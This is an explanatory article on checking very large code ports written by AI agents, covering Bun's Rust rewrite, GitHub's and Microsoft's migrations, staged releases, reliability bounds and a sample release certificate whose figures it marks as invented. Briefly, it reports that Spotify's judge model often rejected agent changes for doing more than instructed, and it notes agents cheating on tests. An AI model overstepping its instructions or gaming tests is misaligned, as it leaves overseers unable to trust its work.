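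The port relied on different checks for different mistakes. Many of the old bugs were memory errors that appeared only with unusual timing, such as when a user's code resized a block of data while Bun was copying it. Tests are poor at finding these errors, but Rust's compiler rejects many of them in safe code, which was Sumner's main reason for the port. The tests mainly had to show that Bun still behaved as before, and tests are much better at that.

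This answer doesn't help with the unsafe code, or with behaviour that the tests never covered. All three regressions above were in untested behaviour. michaellady points out that the team never used differential testing against the Zig version, although it had a working copy.

Kelley's word "unreviewed" is also too strong, because two AI reviewers examined every change before an agent committed it. But nobody published the reviewers' detection rate, which the team could have measured by planting faults. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers caught nearly everything or only the obvious mistakes.

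Kelley also accused Sumner of inventing the claim that Bun had fuzzed its old version. Sumner answered with links to the fuzzing work, which the team had added in November 2025. Kelley was recalling earlier conversations with the team, so both may have been telling the truth.

### The record since the merge

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison checked a copy of Claude Code in July and found Bun 1.4.0 inside, when the latest public release was still 1.3.14. This is good evidence that the port works in a heavily used product, but one application uses only some of Bun's features.

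Everyone else got the Rust version in a stable release on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team has fixed over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.0 and that Bun now passes 1,517 more of the tests for Node.js, the program it aims to replace. The agents wrote the port in eleven days, but the release came fourteen weeks after the merge. Not all of that time went into checking the port, because the release also contained many new features.

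Nobody seems to have published a count of port regressions since July. Version 1.4.3 fixed 166 issues in October (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). A total like that mixes faults from the port with old bugs and faults in new features, so it can't be used to extend the count of 19 port regressions.

Some breakage was intended. The Japanese blog エンジニアノート, in *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), reports moving two small projects to the new version, with four failures:

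| What the project used | Bun 1.3.14 | Bun 1.4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| An old name for a web-server function | Works | Stops with an error |
| A single read from a paused data stream | Returns everything waiting | Returns only the next piece |
| Text from a library in another language | Keeps the text's memory address | Gives only the text |
| A settings file with missing quotation marks | Starts | Refuses to start |

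The blogger treats all four as code to update, and none looks like a translation error. The old function name disappeared because Bun now follows version 26 of Node.js, which had removed it. But the change to data streams could do more harm than most of the 19 regressions, because a program that reads a stream once and expects all the data would lose some of it without any error message.

A count of the port's mistakes should exclude these deliberate changes, but anyone deciding whether to upgrade has to consider them. Bun released them together with the port, which made them harder to separate from mistakes. If a team first releases a port with no deliberate changes, it can treat every difference that users report as a fault.

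The October release also included a port of a program that checks TypeScript code for type errors. The port passed all 51,210 results in the standard test suite. Sumner writes that such tests aren't enough for a program this complex, so the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the port's error messages with the original program's. Each error had to match in file, line, column and error code. The port of Bun itself had lacked this kind of comparison.

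### GitHub merged its port in 128 parts

GitHub migrated the Copilot runtime, the program that runs its coding agent, more slowly. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port to 800,000 lines of Rust that the company could not have afforded without agents. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

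The old program was in TypeScript. GitHub connected the two languages through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call code written in other languages, so GitHub could replace one part of the old program at a time while the rest kept running.

Reviewing this port was still a big job. If the 128 pull requests contained each of the 800,000 lines once, they averaged 6,250 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need almost 16 hours to read each pull request and 2,000 hours to read them all, or about 138 hours a week for 14.5 weeks. Developers typically spend six to ten hours a week on review, so GitHub would have needed 14 to 23 of them to read every line once, and the "human review" may well have been less thorough than that.

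The smaller merges also make faults easier to trace and undo. If a fault appears after the last merge, a developer can test the version halfway through the series, then the version halfway through the part that must contain the cause, and so on. With 128 merges, seven tests are enough to find the responsible one, which holds about 6,250 lines. The team may then be able to undo that merge alone.

Bun's whole port to Rust appears on its main branch as a single change. In *Bun shipped 1M lines in nine days*, Danjou points out that a search for the change that introduced a bug in the port can only end at "the Rust rewrite", and that undoing that change would remove the whole port. Danjou, whose company sells a tool for splitting up large changes, suggests that Bun's team could have made a separate pull request for each of the 52 jobs it had defined for its agents.

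That would have helped reviewers, but the early jobs produced code that didn't work yet, so the team couldn't have released each job's code separately. Danjou also mentions dividing the port by component, which is closer to what GitHub did and more useful for finding faults. The disadvantage is that the old and new parts need temporary code to connect them, which can contain its own bugs. Sumner avoided an incremental port because he expected that code to be painful to maintain.

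Migrating a smaller program in small steps can let a reviewer read all the code. Danjou ported one to Rust, a language he was still learning, in pull requests of a few hundred lines, each short enough to review in one sitting. Agents could have written the code in a few days, but because he read every change, the work took between three weeks and a month.

Bun's port took about fifteen and a half weeks from the first commit to a stable public release, roughly as long as GitHub's, although the two aren't directly comparable because GitHub released parts of its port along the way. Bun's eleven days measure only how quickly agents can produce code that passes its tests.

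### Many small changes at Google and Spotify

Earlier migrations used models more cautiously. In 2025 Google's engineers reported on 39 migrations in which three developers submitted 595 changes over twelve months. A model generated 74% of the changes. A typical task was to widen the ID numbers of customers or other records from 32 to 64 bits so that the system would not run out of numbers. Software found the places that might need editing, the model proposed edits, and developers checked them before sending them for Google's usual review. The developers estimated that this halved the time the work took.

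On average, each migration needed about 15 changes, small enough for people to review in the ordinary way. The model saved people typing and searching, and nobody had to certify a program they hadn't read. Google's figures are therefore good evidence that models can make repetitive edits under supervision, but they don't show how safe those edits would be without it.

Spotify runs its migrations continuously across thousands of repositories. It had long used scripts for simple updates, such as moving every program to a new version of a library, and it added an AI agent for changes too varied for a script. By late 2025, Spotify had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. Each change must build and pass the repository's tests, and a separate model then checks whether the agent followed its instructions. That model rejected about a quarter of the attempts, most often because the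 agent had done more than it was told to, and the agent corrected about half of those.

Spotify runs the same migration in many repositories, so it can try it on a few first. If an instruction is wrong, the same fault may appear in hundreds of programs, but the team can correct the instruction and run the migration again. The approach is weakest in repositories with poor tests, where a bad change can pass unnoticed.

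### What the successful reports leave out

The four cases differ in almost everything that affects how far a reviewer can trust the result.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime | Google | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About a million lines in one merge | 800,000 lines in 128 pull requests | 595 changes in 39 migrations | Over 1,500 pull requests by late 2025 |
| Oracle | The old program's tests | Automated tests | Each program's existing tests | Each repository's existing tests |
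| Who read the code | Two AI reviewers per change, and Sumner in part | Human reviewers | The developer and the usual reviewers | An AI judge and the repository's owners |
| Other checks | Compiler, audits of unsafe code, security reviews, fuzzing | Releases during the port | Builds | Builds |
| Faults found after merging | 19 known regressions | – | – | – |
| Length of follow-up for that count | Eight weeks | – | – | – |

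The dashes mark missing figures. A single count of faults is not enough to compare how well the four approaches work, and Bun may look worse than the others simply because Sumner was more open.

The people reporting these results also have reasons to want good ones. Sumner works for the company that makes Claude, and Toub describes GitHub's Copilot rewriting part of itself. Their figures may still be accurate, and outsiders can check many of Bun's because its code is public. But Sumner and Toub decide what to measure, and Sumner gives exact figures for speed, memory and program size but no figure for the share of the code he read.

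Selection bias is a bigger problem. Anthropic says its developers migrated ten packages in a month, but its guide describes only two of them, Bun and Krieger's internal tool. The other eight may have gone just as well, but a company writing a guide would choose its best examples. Anthropic also notes that a team whose migration fails can delete the branch and try again, which leaves little public record of the failure.

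Published cases can show that a large port is possible, but not how likely it is to succeed, because nobody knows how many companies have tried, how many succeeded, or how many of each published a report. Suppose 100 companies try a port of this size and 40 succeed. If 20 of those 40 publish a report, along with two of the 60 that gave up, readers would find 20 successes in 22 reports. They might conclude that such ports work about 90% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

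The figure of 19 regressions has a similar weakness, because it includes only the ones people had found by 8 July. Another 19 remained if those were half of the total, and 171 if they were a tenth. The count also came six weeks before the first stable release, so most of Bun's users had yet to try the new version. Two months of use inside Claude Code before the public release probably protected those users more than the count reflects.

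Even if 19 were the complete total, it would come from an unusually easy case. Gergely, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well among the conditions for repeating Bun's success. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, and its tests could run unmodified on both the original and the rewrite. The Ladybird port had a similar advantage, since every instruction the new engine produced could be checked against the old engine.

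Many companies that most want to replace an old program have neither good tests nor anyone who remembers how it works. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer porting a million lines in a month. He calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise systems of several million lines in months, and worries that company boards will want to believe it. Measured in lines, Sumner met Microsoft's goal almost three weeks early. But a bank that tried the same with an untested payment system would have to work out what the old program does, and which of its oddities customers rely on, before it could tell whether the new one was right.

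## Releasing in stages and writing the certificate

Claude Code ran on the Rust version of Bun for two months before Bun's stable public release, so the new faults affected one product first. Any team can plan a staged release like this, giving a small share of users the new program while everyone else stays on the old one. The team then increases the share as long as the new program does at least as well as the old.

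### How a staged release works

Suppose the million-line program will serve a shop that handles 100 million requests a day.

1. The team runs both programs behind a router, which sends a random 0.1% of customers to the new one. The router assigns customers, not single requests, so that nobody places an order in one program and looks it up in the other.
2. The team picks an equally large random group of customers on the old program. It compares the two groups over the same hours, looking at errors, response times, refunds and complaints.
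3. If the new program crosses a limit that the team set beforehand, the router automatically returns everyone to the old one. One limit could be twice the old program's error rate, and another could be any payment missing from the bank's records.
4. If the new program stays within the limits, the team moves to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone.

Engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds miners carried to detect gas. Bhati lists a canary among the checks that a high-risk change may need, and suggests that a documentation change needs far less checking.

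The stages limit the harm from a fault that the other checks missed. If the new program fails on one request in 10,000, it causes about 10 failures on its first day, when it handles 0.1% of requests, compared with 10,000 a day after a full release.

Small differences, however, are hard to detect in a small stage. If the old program fails on 20 requests per million and the new one on 40, a day at 0.1% produces about two failures in one group and four in the other, which could easily be chance. A day at 1% produces about 20 and 40, which is unlikely to be chance. Each stage should last long enough to detect the smallest difference the team cares about, and include the busiest hours.

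Going back to the old program also takes preparation. If the new program stores addresses in a new format, the old one may not be able to read them. The team can avoid this by storing addresses in both formats until the last stage ends. It should also practise a rollback during the first stage, when a mistake would affect few customers.

Some harm can't be rolled back. A single request that exposes the whole customer database does its full damage even in a 0.1% release. The team should read the code that could do this, or prove it correct, before any customer uses it. The team can also make some actions reversible for a while, for example by hiding deleted records for 30 days before erasing them or holding large payments for an hour.

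### What failure-free use supports

By the rule of three, three million representative requests without a failure give 95% confidence that at most one request in a million fails. The shop handles 100 million requests a day, so it can collect that many in a day at 3% of traffic. But a failure rate of one in a million still allows 100 failures a day, which would cost $73,000 a year at $2 per fix, or $73 million at $2,000. To claim at most one failure a day with the same confidence, the team would need 300 million requests without a failure, or three days of full traffic.

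The bound covers only failures that somebody notices. If monitoring picks up one failure in ten, the limit rises from one in a million to ten in a million. Unlike a crash, a plausible but wrong price may leave no record, so the team also needs an oracle in live use, such as a nightly comparison of orders with payments.

Requests from the same customer aren't independent, because a customer whose name crashes the program will crash it every time. If the three million requests came from 100,000 customers, counting customers is safer. If none of those customers had a failure, the team can be 95% confident that at most 3 in 100,000 similar customers would have had one over the same period.

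### One failure in a billion hours

Some software must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. To show with 95% confidence that such a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines about 34 years.

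Butler and Finelli's own example sets a stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and they could infer little about the failure rate from a single failure.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which use the failure rate after each bug fix to predict the rate after later ones. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which fixing bugs had reduced one program's failures from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They estimated from the trend that removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough. But at ten inputs a second, finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. The estimate also depends on the trend continuing far beyond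 the data.

They found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 16 days. A monthly billing run might qualify, though the engineers would also have to judge whether each answer was right.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle now than in 1993. At one cent per machine-hour, three billion hours would cost $30 million, which an aircraft maker might pay. But rare situations would have to occur as often in the simulated flights as in real ones, and nobody knows those frequencies to one part in a billion.

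A busy website can gather evidence much faster than an aircraft. The shop receives three billion requests in a month. If none fails, that is enough to support a limit of one failure per billion requests. But this limit is per request, so at the shop's traffic it would still allow a failure every ten days.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest. He and Lorenzo Strigini wrote in 1993 that if someone starts with no useful evidence about a program and it then runs for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is only about 50%.

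### What earlier evidence can add

A team rarely starts with no evidence. Suppose it has tested a module so thoroughly that it gives a 90% chance that the module never fails in normal use, and a 10% chance that it fails once in a million requests. A module of the second kind would get through three million requests without a failure only 5% of the time. After that many failure-free requests, the chance that the module is of the second kind falls from 10% to

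(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%.

If the team had started at 50%, it would have ended at about 5%. The result depends on the starting figure, which is an opinion, so the certificate should state both figures.

A small proved module can also protect users from a large unproved program. Suppose the program asks for a forbidden transfer in at most one request per million, and there is a 1% chance that the module that checks transfers has any relevant defect. The chance that a given request leads to a forbidden transfer is then at most

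0.000001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million.

The multiplication works because the module either has a defect or doesn't, regardless of which request arrives next. But the 1% would be too optimistic if the program and the module's specification were based on the same misreading of a contract, because the module would then approve the transfers it should stop.

### When past use stops being a guide

The operational profile can change. A program that worked for a million domestic customers may fail when the shop opens in a country where people have only one name. Each new group of customers should therefore get its own staged release.

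The inference does not hold at all for attackers, because three million ordinary requests without a failure put no upper limit on the chance that someone searching for a back door will find the one request that opens it. An attacker can also wait until the release is complete.

Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem. If the shop replaces its program every week, each version handles up to 700 million requests, which brings the limit down to about four failures per billion by the end of the week. A company with 10,000 requests a day gets only 70,000 per version, so its limit never falls below 43 per million. Evidence from earlier versions still helps if an update touches one isolated part, but the team has to show that the rest is unaffected.

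If the team releases weekly for a year without a serious incident, it can also claim with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of similar releases would cause one. Like an audit of the process, this claim is of little use once the process changes.

### Two live services moved to Rust

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a service in which AI agents do office work, shows how fast a program can change while people use it. Brekelmans (2026) reports in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* that a small team went from an empty repository in January to worldwide release in about four and a half months. The team then moved the runtime, the core program that runs the service, from Python to Rust while the service was live. Agents wrote most of the code.

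On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day, so they can't have read most of them closely. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change. The engineers wrote specifications and set security boundaries. They concentrated on risky changes, effects on the live service, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. Agents could propose changes but could not decide what was allowed. The team also tested its checks and limited automated loops.

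When a team merges 1,211 changes a day, yesterday's failure-free requests are evidence about a noticeably different program from today's. The team needs to group its merges into releases so it can tell which version handled each request.

Customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, used Cowork before its worldwide release in June. Microsoft said that no Frontier feature had grown faster and that satisfaction was among the highest for its Copilot products (RCPmag, *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork*, 2026). Early access is a useful first stage, but the customers aren't a random sample, and satisfaction is a poor measure of failures. For example, one team used Cowork to compare nearly 4,000 files across two versions of a product, which Microsoft says would otherwise have taken weeks. If Cowork had missed a difference, the team might never have found out.

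Anthropic had to verify a live service when it moved its Messages API, which customers' programs use to access Claude, from Python to Rust. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote a first version of the main request-handling code in about a week. Users of such a service often depend on quirks that no test covers, so the company used the old API as the oracle, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that this verification took months and that the move cut processor use by 70%.

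Bhati cites a wider study that found a similar gap between writing and releasing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Lack of demand may explain some of this gap, but checking and integrating the code also takes time.

### Building an assurance case

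An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. Engineers build one from four parts:

| Part | Example for the transfer module |
|---|---|
| Claim | No transfer creates or destroys money |
| Argument | Only this module can change balances, and every transfer it makes keeps the total the same |
| Evidence | The checked proof, the list of database permissions and the tests of the module's boundary |
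| Assumptions | The compiler, database and hardware work correctly |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without it, a reader might accept a valid proof and never ask whether other code can change balances. A large claim usually depends on several smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Someone who didn't write the case should try to find flaws in it, because its author will tend to look for evidence in its favour.

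Safety standards set how much evidence a claim needs. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, it sets 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must verify 30 of them. At Level D, where the effect would be minor, it sets 26 objectives, two of them with independent verification. At Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, it sets none. Higher levels also require stricter test coverage.

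A software team can copy this idea by doing the most checking on code that could cause permanent harm. It should be strict about making those checks independent. Comparing the code with a specification written by another person, or with results from an older program, would be much more independent than using a second session of the model that wrote the code, which provides hardly any independence.

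DO-178C doesn't require a measured failure rate for software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that standards are unlikely to make this measurement an explicit objective because it won't be practical for every system, and warns that a team that merely follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement is possible. The shop can measure its failure rate within days, so it has no good reason to leave the figure out of the certificate.

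### A sample certificate

The following certificate is for the shop's million-line program, which replaces an older one. The signer completes it after the 3% stage, before releasing the program to everyone. All its results are invented, and a real certificate would give people's names instead of their jobs.

*Program: shop system 1.0. The exact source version and the hash of the shipped file are attached.*

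| Component and claim | Check | Bound, at 95% confidence | Main assumptions | Expires | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfers:** every transfer meets the attached specification | Machine-checked proof, and two people read the specification | No rate, since the proof covers every input | No other code can change balances, and the trusted base is sound | When the module or anything in its trusted base changes | Head of payments |
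| **Permissions and deletion:** the code enforces every rule on the attached list | Two people read all 3,000 lines | None | The list is complete, and the readers missed nothing serious | When the code or the list changes | Head of security |
| **Billing:** bills match the old program's, apart from 41 listed changes | Comparison on one million random requests from March | At most 3 requests in a million differ | Use stays like March's | Before the annual accounts | Head of finance systems |
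| **File readers:** no crash, memory error or timeout | 100 million fuzzing inputs from fixed seeds | At most 3 in 100 million such inputs | The checker detects these failures | When a file reader changes | Head of platform |
| **All 50,000 functions:** few have a serious defect | Random sample of 300, none found defective | At most 1,000 functions | Readers find half of the defective functions | At the next release | Head of engineering |
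| **Live service:** failures are rare in ordinary use | Three million requests in the 3% stage, no failure noticed | At most one request in a million | Monitoring notices every failure, requests are independent and use doesn't change | At the next release, or after 30 days | Head of operations |
| **Shipped file:** it comes from the attached source | Two independent builds gave the same file | None | No intruder controlled both machines | When the file changes | Release engineer |

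*Known problems: 12 open defects, listed in the annex. I know of none that can lose records, expose data or misdirect money.*

*Decision: I have not read most of this program. On the evidence above, I accept the remaining risk and approve its release to 10% of customers and then to everyone. The router will return customers to the old program if the new one crosses any of the attached limits.*

*Signed: the person who owns the release decision, with the date.*

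The certificate contains four statistical bounds, each with 95% confidence. The confidence that all four hold is at least 80%, so nobody should describe the certificate as a whole as 95% certain. The expiry column matters just as much. If an agent edits the transfer module, the first row expires, even if all the tests still pass. The release system should compare each row with the current code and block the next release if any row has expired.

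### Comparing the strategies

None of the strategies bounds the cost of failures, so the second column of the next table gives what each can bound. The hours come from the earlier examples for the million-line program, except those for the proof, which come from libsignal. Times given in days or weeks are rough guesses.

| Strategy | Does it bound residual risk? | Over which inputs? | Accidental or deliberate defects? | Human cost |
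|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | No | Those the reader thinks of | Both, though readers miss many | 100 hours for two people to read 1% of the code |
| Random sampling | Only the share of defective functions | Those the readers think of | Accidental | 15 hours for 300 functions, or 30 with two readers |
| Testing, with planted faults and hidden tests | No | Those in the tests | Mostly accidental, plus some cheating by agents | Several days |
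| Comparison with an old program | The rate of disagreement, if the team draws requests at random | Requests like those in the sample | Accidental | Several days to explain the differences |
| Fuzzing | The rate of detectable failures, once learning is off | Those the fuzzer generates | Mostly accidental, including flaws that attackers could use | A few days to check harnesses and crashes |
| Proof | It rules out breaches of the stated property | Every input the proof covers | Both, if the specification and trusted base are sound | 65 to 260 hours to read the trusted lines |
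| AI review | No, but planted faults allow an estimate | Those the reviewer considers | Mostly accidental | 200 hours to check 1,200 findings |
| Provenance records | No | None | Tampering with builds, and accidental faults with a shared cause | Several days to set up, then regular spot checks |
| Staged release | The rate of failures that somebody notices | Real use during the stages | Accidental | Someone on call for days or weeks |
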